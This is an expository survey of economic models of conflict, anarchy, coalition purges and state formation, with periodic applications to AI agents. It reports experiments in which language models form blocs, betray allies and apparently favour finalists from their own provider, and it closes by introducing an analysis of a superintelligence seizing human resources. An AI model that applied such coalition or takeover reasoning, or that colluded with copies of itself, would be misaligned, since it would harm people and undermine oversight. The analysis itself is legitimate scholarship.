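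Hirshleifer expected the ratio formula to fit an open battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, and the difference formula to fit cases where the loser has refuges or the winner gets tired or distracted. The choice matters because, at *r* = 1, two agents fighting over a prize of 100 waste 50 under one formula and nothing under the other. When Garfinkel and Skaperdas surveyed the field in 2006, they knew of no empirical estimates of these functions, so the percentages above are exact results of an assumed formula for fighting.

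### Producing or taking

So far the prize has been a fixed sum that nobody had to produce. Hobbes's farmers have to produce whatever others might take from them, and guarding it leaves them less time to farm. Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit the economist Trygve Haavelmo with the first model of this trade-off, in 1954. It had little influence, and interest revived only after public choice economists, who apply economic methods to politics, took up anarchy in the 1970s. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) surveys their literature. Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer published an early model in 1974, and Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas later developed the versions that most economists now use.

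In the simplest version, each of two agents divides its resources between arms and production. All the output goes into a common pot, and each agent's share of the pot follows Tullock's formula. If *r* = 1, one more unit of arms raises an agent's share but takes one unit out of the pot, and the agent bears that loss in proportion to its share. In equilibrium, each agent spends a quarter of their combined resources on arms. If each starts with 100, each puts 50 into arms, produces 50, and ends up with half of what it could have had. More generally, identical agents put the fraction *r*/(1 + *r*) of their resources into arms.

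*Production Conflict Models* distinguishes this kind of economy from a fixed-prize contest because a newcomer brings its own labour, whereas an extra agent in a fixed-prize contest only adds another claimant. The added labour helps less than one might hope. With *r* = 1, each of ten agents puts 90 of its 100 into arms, and together they produce 100, the same amount one agent could have made if left alone.

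If one agent starts with 120 and the other with 80, each still puts 50 into arms. They contribute 70 and 30 to the pot, and each takes home 50, so the poorer agent catches up completely. Hirshleifer (1991) named this tendency in *The Paradox of Power* and explained that poorer contenders have reason to fight harder. Most of what a poor agent can hope to gain comes from the other agent's production, so it puts a larger share of its resources into taking.

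In *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, Caruso works out from Hirshleifer's model that two agents in conflict end up with equal amounts unless one starts with more than three times as much as the other. Past that ratio, the poorer agent puts everything into arms, and the gap narrows but doesn't close. Agents that start with 160 and 40, for example, finish with about 61 and 49. In this model, whenever the ratio exceeds three, the poorer agent ends up better off than if each had kept what it could produce in safety, so it would lose from secure property.

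The paradox applies to differences in wealth, not in skill at fighting. It assumes that a unit of arms counts the same whoever owns it. In the previous table, the strong agent's effort counted for more, and the weak agent ended up with almost nothing. Hirshleifer found that even when agents differ only in wealth, the richer side gains relative to the poorer one if conflict is decisive enough. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that initial wealth starts to affect power if agents dislike risk or if their products are worth more in combination.

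Being more productive can also put an agent at a disadvantage. Suppose both agents have 100 units of resources, but the first makes four units of output from each unit and the second makes one. The first agent gives up four times as much output for each unit it puts into arms, so it arms half as heavily, with about 42 units against 83. It produces most of the combined output of 250 but gets only a third of it, about 83. Its rival gets 167, more than the 100 it could have produced in complete peace. In *Cooperation, Conflict and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992), Skaperdas concludes more generally that an agent's power falls as the market value of its resources rises, other things being equal. Garfinkel and Skaperdas see the same pattern in the kings, lords and knights who for much of history lived well by coercing others rather than by producing much. Similarly, the artificial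 agents that do the most useful work may not be the ones that prevail.

Skaperdas's model, as Caruso sets it out, has three kinds of equilibrium. If arms are ineffective and the agents are about equally productive, neither agent arms, provided an unarmed agent can keep a share. If arms are somewhat more effective and the agents differ enough in productivity, only the less productive agent arms. The other submits and goes on producing, so nobody fights even though one side clearly dominates. If arms are highly effective and the agents are about equally productive, both arm.

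### The price of an armed peace

Agents who settle their disputes avoid the damage of war but may still devote resources to arms to back up their demands. Garfinkel and Skaperdas separate these two losses by letting agents arm first and negotiate afterwards. Take two agents with 100 each and *r* = 1 again, and suppose that a fight would destroy 40% of the pot. If they expect to fight, each puts 50 into arms and ends up with 30 on average. If they expect to divide the pot according to their chances of winning, each still puts 50 into arms but ends up with 50. Settling saves each agent the 20 that war would have destroyed, but leaves it with 50 less than the 100 it would have had if neither had armed.

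A different rule for dividing the pot can reduce arming without an enforcer. Suppose the agents guarantee each other what they would get by fighting and split equally what they save by not fighting. Part of each agent's share then no longer depends on its arms, so in the example each arms with 37.5 instead of 50 and ends up with 62.5.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that valuing the future can give agents more reason to fight if victory changes the balance of power for good, whereas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma it gives them more reason to keep the peace. Suppose a fight now would destroy half the current pot, but the winner could then put both agents' resources to work, 200 per period, without needing arms. Armed peace gives each agent 50 per period. Fighting gives each an even chance of winning, so it yields 25 on average now and 100 on average in every later period. Fighting is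 the better choice for any discount factor above one third. The bargaining range from Fearon's analysis still exists in the current period, but a split of today's pot cannot compensate an agent for giving up the chance to win all the later ones.

These sums leave out trade and invention. Agents may refuse to trade if protecting the goods would use up more than they gain from the exchange, and may not bother to invent something that others will take. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe how trade in a contested resource can encourage so much extra arming that the traders would have been better off not trading.

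### How long anarchy can last

Hirshleifer thought anarchy could be orderly. His examples, in the book version of *Anarchy and its breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 2009), include Chicago's gangs during Prohibition, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females. In each case the rivals hold and defend something. He distinguished this from "amorphy", where resources are so hard to hold that nobody tries to defend them, as when fish feed in the open sea.

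*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) gives two conditions for such an order to last. First, decisiveness must be low, meaning that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns. If it is high, a side with slightly more arms can seize most of the resources and use them to arm further, until it dominates the rest. Second, incomes must stay above the minimum an agent needs to survive. In the production model with *r* = 1 and 100 each, *n* agents get 100/*n* apiece. If an agent needs 15, six can continue indefinitely with just under 17 each, but a seventh would push everyone below the minimum.

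Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, notes that the collapse in Hirshleifer's model is abrupt and comes at a level of decisiveness above one. That model treats each side as a single agent. Hausken instead modeled groups whose members can leave the fighting to one another, and found that the mixture of fighting and production stays stable even when decisiveness is high, although it becomes easier to upset. Free-riding weakens a group in battle, but it also makes one group less likely to take over the others. That protection would be lost if an artificial agent could prevent free-riding by making its copies fight on command.

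### The peace dividend

The peace dividend is the most that agents would jointly pay for an institution that ends their conflict. It equals their total payoff under the institution, before paying for it, minus their total payoff without it. For a fixed prize of 100 and *r* = 1, the dividend is 50 for two equal agents, 90 for ten equal agents, and 32 for two agents when one fights four times as well as the other. The ten agents would therefore gain by setting up a ruler or court that cost 80 to run, but the unequal pair should refuse one that cost 40.

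The dividend depends on what the agents would do without the institution and on how much the institution can stop. In the armed-peace example, going from open war to complete disarmament would be worth 140 to the two producers together. An institution that prevented fights but left their arms untouched would be worth 40 to them if they would otherwise fight, and nothing if they were already settling their disputes.

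Peace can leave one agent worse off even when the dividend is large. The two agents whose productivity differs fourfold produce 250 under anarchy and could produce 500 in peace, a dividend of 250. But if each kept its own product in peace, the less productive agent would have 100 instead of the 167 it has under anarchy. It would need at least 67 from the other agent before agreeing to peace, and the two would still have to settle how to divide the remaining gain.

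A dividend also does not guarantee that anyone will pay for the institution. Bose (2016), in *Contributing to public defense in a contest model*, adds a stage before the Tullock contest in which contestants can fund a public defender to help whichever of them is attacked. In the model, they fund the defender and nobody fights if their resources are not too unequal. But Bruner and Boyce (2013), in *Voluntary Contributions to Property Rights*, found that laboratory subjects under anarchy gave nothing towards property rights unless they could commit in advance, and gave less than the theory predicts when they could. When subjects could commit, stronger property rights reduced conflict and increased production, as predicted.

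Letting people form groups didn't solve the problem either. Smith, Skarbek and Wilson, in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, gave participants a commodity they could use to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves from plunder. In one version, participants could also form groups and pool what they had. They cooperated no more than participants who had to act alone, and the groups may have made the conflict worse.

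## Which coalition comes out on top

Most of the contests described so far are between single agents, or between groups that act as one. But a group has to form before it can fight, and its members still have to deal with one another after they win. Economists have several models of who prevails when the stronger side can take what it wants. Most of these models leave out the losses from fighting, which makes it easier to see how the distribution of power determines who wins.

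### A pecking order without coalitions

In the simplest model, agents can't form coalitions. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) ranks agents by strength, assumes that everyone knows the ranking, and lets a stronger agent take anything a weaker one has. A jungle equilibrium is a division of goods in which no agent wants anything it could take.

Suppose the goods are houses and each agent can live in only one. The strongest agent takes the house it likes best, the next strongest takes its favourite among the rest, and so on down the ranking. No agent then has a reason to seize another house, because stronger agents hold all the ones it would prefer. If there were no limit on how much each agent could use, the strongest would take everything.

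This division is efficient in the economists' sense, meaning that no other division would make one agent better off without making another worse off. The strongest agent would lose from any change to its house. If that house stays the same, the second strongest would lose from any change to its own, and so on down the ranking. Efficiency is a weak reason to favor this division, since the weakest agents may get nothing if the goods run out. When agents have to produce the goods, the outcome may not even be efficient, because the strongest agent doesn't care what is left for the others and may choose a wasteful way of making what it wants.

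Nobody fights in the jungle, because the weaker agent knows it would lose and gives way. Rubinstein remarks that societies often create rituals that help people recognise relative power and so avoid the losses that conflict causes. If agents can learn their ranking only by fighting, as Hobbes thought, they can't avoid those losses. Power need not be physical, and Richter and Rubinstein (2024) also count seniority, rhetoric and charm. In *Equilibrium in a civilized jungle* (Rubinstein and Yildiz, 2022), an agent needs strength and must also be able to justify its claim by some accepted standard.

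The jungle model leaves out the main threat to Hobbes's strongest person, a confederacy of weaker people. Piccione wrote that he and Rubinstein planned to add coalitions, but that the stability of coalitions looked like "a subtle issue".

### Robbery in groups

*Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) models Hobbesian anarchy by letting any coalition of agents take from any less powerful one. The robbery always succeeds, and the robbers lose nothing by it. Power may depend on what agents currently own, so each robbery can change who is able to rob whom next.

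Suppose a coalition's power is its total wealth, and agents A, B and C own 100 units between them. An agent with more than half can take everything from the other two. An equal three-way division doesn't last, because any two agents can rob the third and end up with 50 each. Neither of them can then rob the other, because they are equally rich, so the new division lasts.

A division of 50 for A and 25 each for B and C can also last. A and B could rob C, with 75 units of power against 25, but B has reason to refuse, because if A gained anything, it would own more than half and could then take everything from B. If B kept all the loot, A would have no reason to help, and B alone is no stronger than C. C is safe without any promise of protection because B needs it as a counterweight to A.

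Jordan represents a balance of power by a stable set of divisions. A set is stable if no single robbery leads from one division in it to another, and some robbery leads into it from any division outside. In the example, the stable set consists of 100, 0, 0; 50, 50, 0; and 50, 25, 25, with the agents in any order. Jordan proved that a stable set is always finite. Property can therefore exist without an enforcer, but only in a few patterns, and a small accident can upset them. If C lost 5 of its 25 units, A would own more than half of what remained and could take it all.

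According to *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009), the balance of power is usually too delicate to support every efficient outcome. The result also depends on how power is defined. In *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (2015), a robbery succeeds if most of the agents who gain or lose by it support it, so power depends on numbers rather than wealth. Exactly one stable set treats all agents alike when their number is odd, but none does when it is even and at least four.

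### Coalitions that survive their own victory

In Jordan's games, the victims of a robbery remain and can join later coalitions. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin instead consider games in which the losers are removed for good, as after a purge. They published the theory in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*.

Each agent has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. A coalition with more than half the power of the agents still in the game can expel the rest. The survivors divide the benefits of ruling in proportion to their power. They face a commitment problem, because no agent can bind itself not to carry out another purge, so an agent that helps win one purge may be expelled in the next.

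An agent prefers above all to belong to the coalition that ends up ruling. Among the coalitions that include it, it prefers the one with the least total power, because its share of the benefits is then largest. An agent of power 5 gets 42% of the benefits in a coalition with a total power of 12, but only 23% in one with a total power of 22.

A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller self-enforcing coalition with more than half of the larger one's power. This definition always refers to smaller coalitions, so it isn't circular, and a single agent is self-enforcing because it has nobody left to throw out. The smaller coalition must be self-enforcing because agents look ahead and won't join a purge if they expect to be purged next.

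We find the ruling coalition by starting with single agents and working up through pairs, threes and so on to the whole population. For each group, we list the smaller coalitions inside it that have more than half its power and are self-enforcing. If the list is empty, the group stays together. Otherwise the coalition on the list with the least total power takes over, because each of its members gets a larger share there than in any other coalition on the list, and together they have enough power to impose it on the rest of the group. The ruling coalition is unique as long as no two coalitions have the same power.

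Suppose four agents have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. Their total power is 22, so a coalition needs more than 11 to throw out the rest. The agent with power 10 ("agent 10") can't do that alone.

No pair of agents with unequal power is self-enforcing, because the stronger member has more than half of the pair's power and can expel the weaker. Two agents with exactly equal power could stay together, and copies of one program might form such a pair.

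Agents 3, 4 and 5 have 12 units of power in total, and none has more than half. Any two could throw out the third, but the stronger of the two would then throw out the weaker. The weaker one therefore refuses to take part, and the three stay together. By contrast, agent 10 has more than half the power in any group of three that includes it.

Seven coalitions short of the whole group have more than 11 units of power:

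| Coalition | Total power | Strongest member's share | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 10 | 13 | 77% | 10 throws out 3 |
| 4, 10 | 14 | 71% | 10 throws out 4 |
| 5, 10 | 15 | 67% | 10 throws out 5 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 12 | 42% | The coalition lasts |
| 3, 4, 10 | 17 | 59% | 10 throws out 3 and 4 |
| 3, 5, 10 | 18 | 56% | 10 throws out 3 and 5 |
| 4, 5, 10 | 19 | 53% | 10 throws out 4 and 5 |

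Agents 3, 4 and 5 form the only lasting coalition, so they take over and throw out agent 10, the strongest. Agent 10 can't save itself by offering agent 5 a larger share, because it could break that promise once agents 3 and 4 were gone. More generally, Acemoglu and colleagues expect three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones.

Changing the powers slightly can change the winner completely:

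| Powers | Who ends up ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | They outweigh 10, and none of them outweighs the other two |
| 3, 4, 8, 10 | 3, 8 and 10 | 8 would throw out 3 and 4 if 10 were gone, but 3, 8 and 10 can stay together |
| 2, 3, 6, 10 | All four | If any one of them left, the strongest of the others could rule alone |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 alone | It outweighs the other three combined |

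Extra power doesn't always help an agent. With rivals of power 3, 4 and 5, an agent of power 10 or 11 gets nothing, while an agent of power 13 gets everything. Agent 10 would do better if it could visibly and permanently reduce its power to 4.5. The ruling coalition would then be 3, 4 and 4.5, with agent 5 excluded, and the weakened agent would get 39% of the benefits. The reduction would have to be permanent because the others would have no reason to admit an agent that could quickly recover its strength.

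The outcome also depends on how much power a coalition needs to throw an agent out, which may be much more than half if defenders have the advantage. At a threshold of 70%, agents 3, 4 and 5 are too weak to remove agent 10, and the ruling coalition becomes 3, 4 and 10. Agents 5 and 10 could now form a lasting pair, because agent 10 has only 67% of their combined power, too little to remove agent 5. Agents 3 and 4 therefore risk being thrown out by that pair, so they side with the strongest agent against the second strongest.

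The coalition of 3, 4 and 5 also depends on agent 3 being patient. If agent 3 helps agent 4 throw out agent 5, its share rises from 25% to 43% for one period, and then agent 4 throws it out too. With a discount factor *δ*, staying loyal is worth 0.25/(1 − *δ*), which is more than 0.43 if *δ* is above about 0.42. A less patient agent 3 would help throw out agent 5, and agent 4 would end up ruling alone.

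The theory assumes that agents know one another's power, that power adds up when they combine, and that they can throw someone out permanently and without loss. If agent 5 could pass for an agent of power 8, agents 3 and 4 would be afraid to join it against agent 10. If the losers kept their power after being thrown out, agent 10 could wait for the winners to quarrel, then offer to help one side. The theory is therefore more useful for showing why the strongest agent may lose than for predicting the winner when nobody can measure power accurately.

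### When everyone is an enemy

Agents can form such coalitions only if they are free to choose sides. Zhang, Li and Mei (2025), in *Power Allocation Games on Signed Networks*, instead fix which countries are friends and which are enemies, and study how each country divides its power between attacking enemies, supporting friends and keeping some at home. Attacking an enemy also adds to the attacker's own safety, so when two enemies aim the same amount of power at each other, the effects cancel out.

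A country is safe if its attacks, its home defence and the support of its friends add up to more than its enemies send against it. It is precarious if the two are equal, and in danger if its enemies send more. Each country first wants to stay out of danger. After that, it wants to keep as many friends as possible out of danger and as many enemies as possible from being safe.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if all countries are enemies, they cannot all be safe in equilibrium. They arrange the countries in a circle and suppose that every one is safe. Each country's margin of safety must then be larger than the power its neighbour could still redirect against it, or the neighbour would redirect it. Adding up the margins cancels every attack and leaves only the power that countries keep at home. This total would have to exceed all the power not already aimed at a neighbour, which is impossible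 because the power kept at home is part of that power.

If one agent has more power than all the others combined, it is the only safe one in every equilibrium. Otherwise, there is always an equilibrium in which no agent is safe. For example, when four agents have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest can aim 3 units at the agent with power 3, 3 at the agent with power 4 and 4 at the agent with power 5. Each of them aims the same amount back, and the agents with powers 4 and 5 aim their remaining unit at each other. All four are then precarious, and none can do better by redirecting its power.

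The same four agents threw out the strongest when they could choose their own allies. Fixed hostility therefore protects agent 10 from a coalition, but it leaves everybody insecure, with all their power used for attacks. Zhang and colleagues also tested their model on data from the Second World War, and it predicted which countries were safe with a yearly accuracy above 70%. Their general result is less bleak than the case of universal hostility suggests, because every pattern of friends and enemies has at least one equilibrium in which no country is in danger.

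### Balancing against the strong or joining them

Scholars of international relations distinguish between balancing, in which weaker states combine against a strong one, and bandwagoning, in which they join it. Agents 3, 4 and 5 balanced against agent 10 because they calculated where each alliance would lead. Agents in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tribute model, from the mid-1990s, calculate much less, and their alliances grow out of past dealings.

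Ten actors sit in a circle, each with some wealth. From time to time, one of them demands 250 units from another, which pays or fights, whichever costs less. A fight costs each side a quarter of its opponent's wealth, so a target without allies pays in full only if the actor making the demand has more than 1,000. Actors become more committed to each other when one pays the other or when they fight on the same side, and less committed when they fight on opposite sides. In later fights, they contribute wealth to the side they are more committed to.

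In Axelrod's simulations, clusters of committed actors formed and behaved much like single, larger actors. An actor typically joined a stronger one by paying tribute to avoid a fight. The payment committed it to the stronger actor, and it then helped extract tribute from the next victim. These commitments could also hurt the strong, because weak clients sometimes drew a powerful protector into expensive wars.

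Balancing can benefit allies even when they never fight side by side. *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (Hakobyan, Shah and Marden, 2026) studies two players who face the same opponent on separate fronts, where whoever commits more resources to a contest wins it. In the main example, scaled up by a factor of 100, player A has 40 units of resources and competes for contests worth 12, while player B has 120 units and competes for contests worth 10. The opponent has 100 units to divide between the two fronts.

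In equilibrium, the opponent sends about 76 units against A and 24 against B, and A wins 3.2 on average and B 9.0. If B gives A 20 units, A's front becomes harder to win with few units and B's becomes easier. The opponent still shifts units towards A, sending 85 against A and 15 against B, because an extra unit now gains it more on A's front, where there is more to win back. A's average winnings rise to 4.2 and B's to 9.2, so the transfer benefits B as well as A.

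The allies don't need to know exactly how strong the opponent is. In this example, the formula of Hakobyan and colleagues implies that some gift is certain to help both allies if their estimate is off by less than about 24%. If the opponent is weaker than this margin allows for, it leaves B alone anyway, and B gets nothing for its gift. In other cases, no gift of resources helps both allies. Shah and Marden (2026), in *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games*, found that both allies can gain in almost every case if they can hand over contests as well as resources.

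These alliances are easier to sustain than the coalition of 3, 4 and 5 because the allies cannot attack each other. When allies can attack each other, a weak agent deciding whether to balance has to consider its partners as well as its enemy. Agents 2, 3 and 6 could throw out agent 10, by 11 to 10, but agent 6 would then outweigh the other two combined. Agents 2 and 3 are better off keeping agent 10 as protection against agent 6.

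Balancing against a strong agent is therefore most attractive when the weak agents could win together and would be safe from one another afterwards. They have to know which agent is strongest and combine before it defeats them one at a time. Joining the strong agent makes more sense when it is already stronger than all the others combined, since resistance would only add to the losses. It also makes sense when a weak agent has no allies within reach, or when the strong agent can commit to keeping its promises. Whether joining is bearable depends on how the strong agent treats those it has beaten.

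### Blocs among language models

In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) had language models vote one another out of a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Each game had seven players, drawn at random from a pool of models and given anonymous names. In each of five rounds, every player chose another for a private conversation, made a speech to the group, and cast a secret vote to eliminate someone. The five eliminated players then chose the winner from the two who remained.

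Over 999 games with 49 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most successful. It won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, whereas equally skilled players would each win about 14%. The next best model, GPT-5.2, won 31%. A group that could recognise such a strong player would have good reason to vote it out early, as agents 3, 4 and 5 did with agent 10. Anonymity made this difficult, because players could judge one another only by what they said and did in that game. Murphy did not report a version with the models' names visible, so we don't know how much anonymity helped GPT-5.5.

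Votes in *Agent Island* count equally, so GPT-5.5 had no more voting power than the weakest model. Its advantage was persuasion, one of Richter and Rubinstein's softer forms of power. Eliminated players also voted in the final, whereas losers in Acemoglu and colleagues' theory have no further influence. A player that betrayed its allies might therefore reach the final and lose there.

The models formed blocs. In a game that Murphy excerpts at length, two players agreed in the first round not to vote against each other, and one of them later made a similar pact with a third player. When five players were left, these three voted together to eliminate a fourth. That player had pointed out that two of them used nearly the same phrases in their speeches, and all three gave this accusation as a reason for their votes. They eliminated the fifth player in the next round. Two of the three then voted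 out the other one, ending the pact from the first round.

This resembles the series of purges that a self-enforcing coalition avoids, but the rules required one player to leave in every round until only two remained, so no group of three could have stayed together. The models also received no reward for winning, and Murphy warns that they might behave differently with more at stake.

The final votes contain some evidence that models favoured finalists from their own provider without having agreed to do so. When the two finalists came from different companies, voters from a finalist's provider were 8.3 percentage points more likely than other voters to support that finalist. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models. For Anthropic's it was 3.7 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Because the names were anonymous, voters could have recognised a model from their own provider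 only by its style, or they may have preferred arguments like their own. The preference may also have helped GPT-5.5, since many of the other strong models were from OpenAI. Murphy acknowledges that a model's score may depend on which other models are in the game.

Stable coalitions also require agents that choose consistently. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 agents to form teams for tasks, where a team's value came from its members' combined skills minus a penalty for coordination. The agents could not use force. The researchers counted a set of teams as stable if no agent preferred to move to another team. With ordinary prompts, the result was stable in 41.8% of cases. Asking the agents to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and a procedure for comparing teams raised it to 73.2%.

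Many of the teams were too close in value for the models to tell apart reliably. Guo and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's choices became nearly random when two options differed by less than about 0.15, and teams could differ by as little as 0.08. An agent whose choices change from one query to the next can break up a coalition it has no reason to leave. These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may choose more consistently. But agent 3 stays loyal only because it can look two purges ahead, which is harder than comparing two teams.

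Two other experiments reported "tribes" among AI agents that compete for a scarce resource. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), language-model agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit from a system with limited capacity. They often did worse than if they had flipped coins, and more capable agents made the system fail more often. Mori and Johnson sorted the agents into aggressive (27.3%), conservative (24.7%) and opportunistic (48.1%) tribes. These labels describe how the agents behaved but don't show that members of a tribe pooled their power, which a coalition requires.

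In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) used seven copies of small, old language models such as GPT-2. In each round, a model predicted how many agents would seek the resource next. Separate code then calculated an agent's chance of seeking it from this prediction and the agent's "disposition", a number between 0 and 1 that determined whether it tended to follow the prediction or do the opposite. An agent won the round if it sought the resource when there was enough, or stayed away when there was not.

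The agents usually settled into two opposing tribes of three, plus one loner, within about 50 rounds. When the resource was scarce, the tribes reduced overload compared with similar agents without tribes, because at most three or four agents moved together instead of all seven. When the resource was plentiful, the tribes made overload slightly worse. With room for only one agent, the system was overloaded 91.5% of the time, yet tribe members who tended to follow the predictions won 84.2% of their rounds.

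Johnson had written much of this tribal behaviour into the code. A separate program tracked each agent's loyalty to its tribe and moved it to a tribe with a similar disposition when its loyalty fell too low. The starting dispositions were also evenly spaced, with three above one half, three below and one exactly at it, and the tribes that appeared were divided the same way. The tribes couldn't attack or expel anyone, so the experiment can't test which coalition would win a fight. Johnson leaves open whether such agents would form groups through repeated interaction alone.

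## How a dominant power moves from plunder to protection

The winning coalitions described so far divide a prize that already exists. If the losers produced that prize and could produce more next year, the winner also has to decide how much to leave them. A ruler may collect more from people who expect to keep part of what they make. Hobbes only hinted at this reason for restraint, but economists have worked it out.

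### Olson's bandits

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) takes this idea from the career of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, yet most of those in his territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit would take it. A "stationary bandit" who keeps other thieves out can come back next year, so he gains by leaving his victims enough to make production worthwhile.

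Suppose a ruler's subjects would produce 100 a year without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces production by 1. A tax of 20% brings in 16, a tax of 50% brings in 25, and a tax of 60% brings in only 24. A ruler who wants the most revenue therefore sets the tax at 50%. The subjects produce 50 and keep 25, which is harsh, but they would have no reason to produce anything if bandits took it all.

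A ruler who takes half of production gets half of any increase, so he has a reason to provide public goods such as roads and courts. A road that costs 10 is worth building for him only if it adds more than 20 to production, so he won't build one that adds 15, even though society as a whole would gain. Olson calls this stake an encompassing interest, and a larger stake gives a ruler more reason to care about total production.

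Rulers who also earn income of their own have a larger stake in the economy than those who only collect taxes. In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, McGuire and Olson (1996) proved that a ruling majority with its own earnings transfers less to itself than an autocrat would, and transfers nothing if its share of all earnings is large enough. In the example, leaving public goods aside, a ruling coalition that earns 30% of the income and pays its own taxes does best with a tax rate of about 29%, and one that earns half or more does best with no tax. Outsiders should therefore fare better under a dominant coalition of producers than under one that only fights.

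The ruler also has to be the only one taking from the subjects. If two warlords tax the same people independently, each ignores the revenue the other loses when production falls. In the example, each sets a tax of one third and production drops to 33. Together the warlords collect 22 instead of the 25 a single ruler would collect, and the subjects keep only 11. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, likewise conclude that rule by competing warlords is worse than rule by one, for the warlords as well as their subjects.

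### Protection agencies and protection rackets

Olson thought that nobody had ever found a large society that achieved peace by agreement among its members. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), described a route to peace that needs neither conquest nor a general agreement. People in a state of nature first band together to defend one another, and then some start agencies that sell protection. Eventually, clients of two agencies have a dispute, and the agencies fight because they disagree about who is right.

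If one of two rival agencies usually wins their fights, the other's clients switch to it. If each wins near its own headquarters, clients move or switch until a border forms between the agencies. If they are evenly matched and fight often, they agree to obey a common judge to avoid wasteful battles. In all three cases, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system, which Nozick calls the dominant protective association. Protection tends towards monopoly because an agency's value to its clients depends on its strength relative to its rivals, so the second-strongest in a district may be worth very little.

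Some people will still prefer to enforce their own rights. The association forbids them to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable. Nozick argues that it then owes them compensation, and that the cheapest way to compensate them is to protect them. By doing so, the association becomes a minimal state, although nobody intended to create one.

Nozick wanted to show that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights, so he assumed that the dominant protective association would respect them. Without that assumption, nothing in his account prevents the association from robbing its own clients. Smith and colleagues based a laboratory experiment on Nozick's account, and the groups their subjects formed did not reduce conflict.

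*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) starts from the fact that guards who can stop a bandit can also rob the people they guard. In its model, peasants divide their time between working and protecting what they produce. In the simplest example, a peasant who spends a fraction *x* of the time on protection keeps a fraction *x* of the output, and so ends up with *x*(1 − *x*). This is highest when *x* is one half, which leaves the peasant with a quarter of what full-time work would produce. People turn to banditry until bandits get no more than peasants do. In a population of 1,000, half become bandits, and the other 500 produce as much as 250 would working full time.

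A ruler takes over and hires guards, who protect everyone more efficiently than the peasants could protect themselves. He also needs an elite corps to supervise the guards and extract tribute. He is better at taking things than the bandits were, so a peasant who spends a fraction *x* of the time on protection now keeps only *x*² of the output. A peasant does best by spending two thirds of the time resisting the ruler, and then keeps 4/27, or about 0.15, of what full-time work would produce, compared with 0.25 under anarchy.

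With an elite corps of 100, the ruler needs 90 guards to end banditry completely. The remaining 810 people farm and produce 270, slightly more than before. The ruler keeps about 122 of this after paying his staff, and everyone else is worse off than under anarchy. If the elite corps made up more than a sixth of the population, total output would be lower too.

This result differs from Olson's because Konrad and Skaperdas's ruler can't commit to taking less than he is able to take, so his subjects waste time trying to stop him. Olson's subjects know the tax rate and expect to keep the rest, though Olson concedes that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible, since nobody in the society is strong enough to enforce them. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, the peasants gain from having a ruler only if he is less effective at taking from them than the bandits were.

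Competition among rulers doesn't help peasants who can't leave. If anyone can become a lord, lords hire warriors to fight over land until nearly all the savings from shared protection are gone, and output falls almost to its level under anarchy. Self-governing villages would be the best arrangement for peasants if there were no lords. But villagers tend to leave defence to one another, so the villages stay small. In Konrad and Skaperdas's examples, they can't survive next to larger predatory states.

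### How a thief can become an enforcer

In Nozick's and Konrad and Skaperdas's accounts, somebody sets out to provide protection. Anderlini, Felli and Piccione (2024), in *The Emergence of Enforcement*, show how an agent can protect others merely by robbing them. Each agent in their model can cooperate, which makes it richer, or arm itself, which lets it rob anyone weaker. Robbery costs more the more an agent takes, and robbing someone who holds stolen goods costs less.

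In the paper's example, B is stronger than C. Each has 100, and each would have 110 if both cooperated. B does best by arming and taking 80 from C at a cost of 60, which leaves B with 120 and C with 20, so the two never cooperate. (The paper's text sometimes gives the cost as 40, but its formula gives 60.)

A third agent, A, is stronger than both B and C. If B and C cooperate, A takes 40 from each and leaves them with 70 apiece. If B robs C instead, the loot makes B a better target, and A takes 120 from B alone, leaving B with 100 + 80 − 60 − 120 = 0. B therefore leaves C alone, although A has made no threat and has no interest in justice. A's arrival raises C's payoff from 20 to 70 and lowers B's from 120 to 70.

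Anderlini and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists whenever there are enough agents and one is stronger than each of the others, however the rest rank among themselves. The agents don't have to meet again for it to hold. But if A has many lieutenants, each with someone weaker to rob, there is also an equilibrium in which all the lieutenants rob, because A then takes so little from each that none has a reason to stop.

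The argument also depends on the loot lasting long enough to be stolen again. An agent that steals money becomes a better target for robbery, but one that steals an hour of processor time and uses it has nothing left for A to take. Anderlini and colleagues do not consider that a thief might spend the loot on defence, which would make the thief harder to rob.

### Thompson's superintelligence

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) applies this literature to an AI far more capable than any human. The AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc for making paperclips. Many writers on AI safety expect such a system to take what it wants and destroy humanity in the process. Thompson considers four situations, starting with one where people still have some control over the AI.

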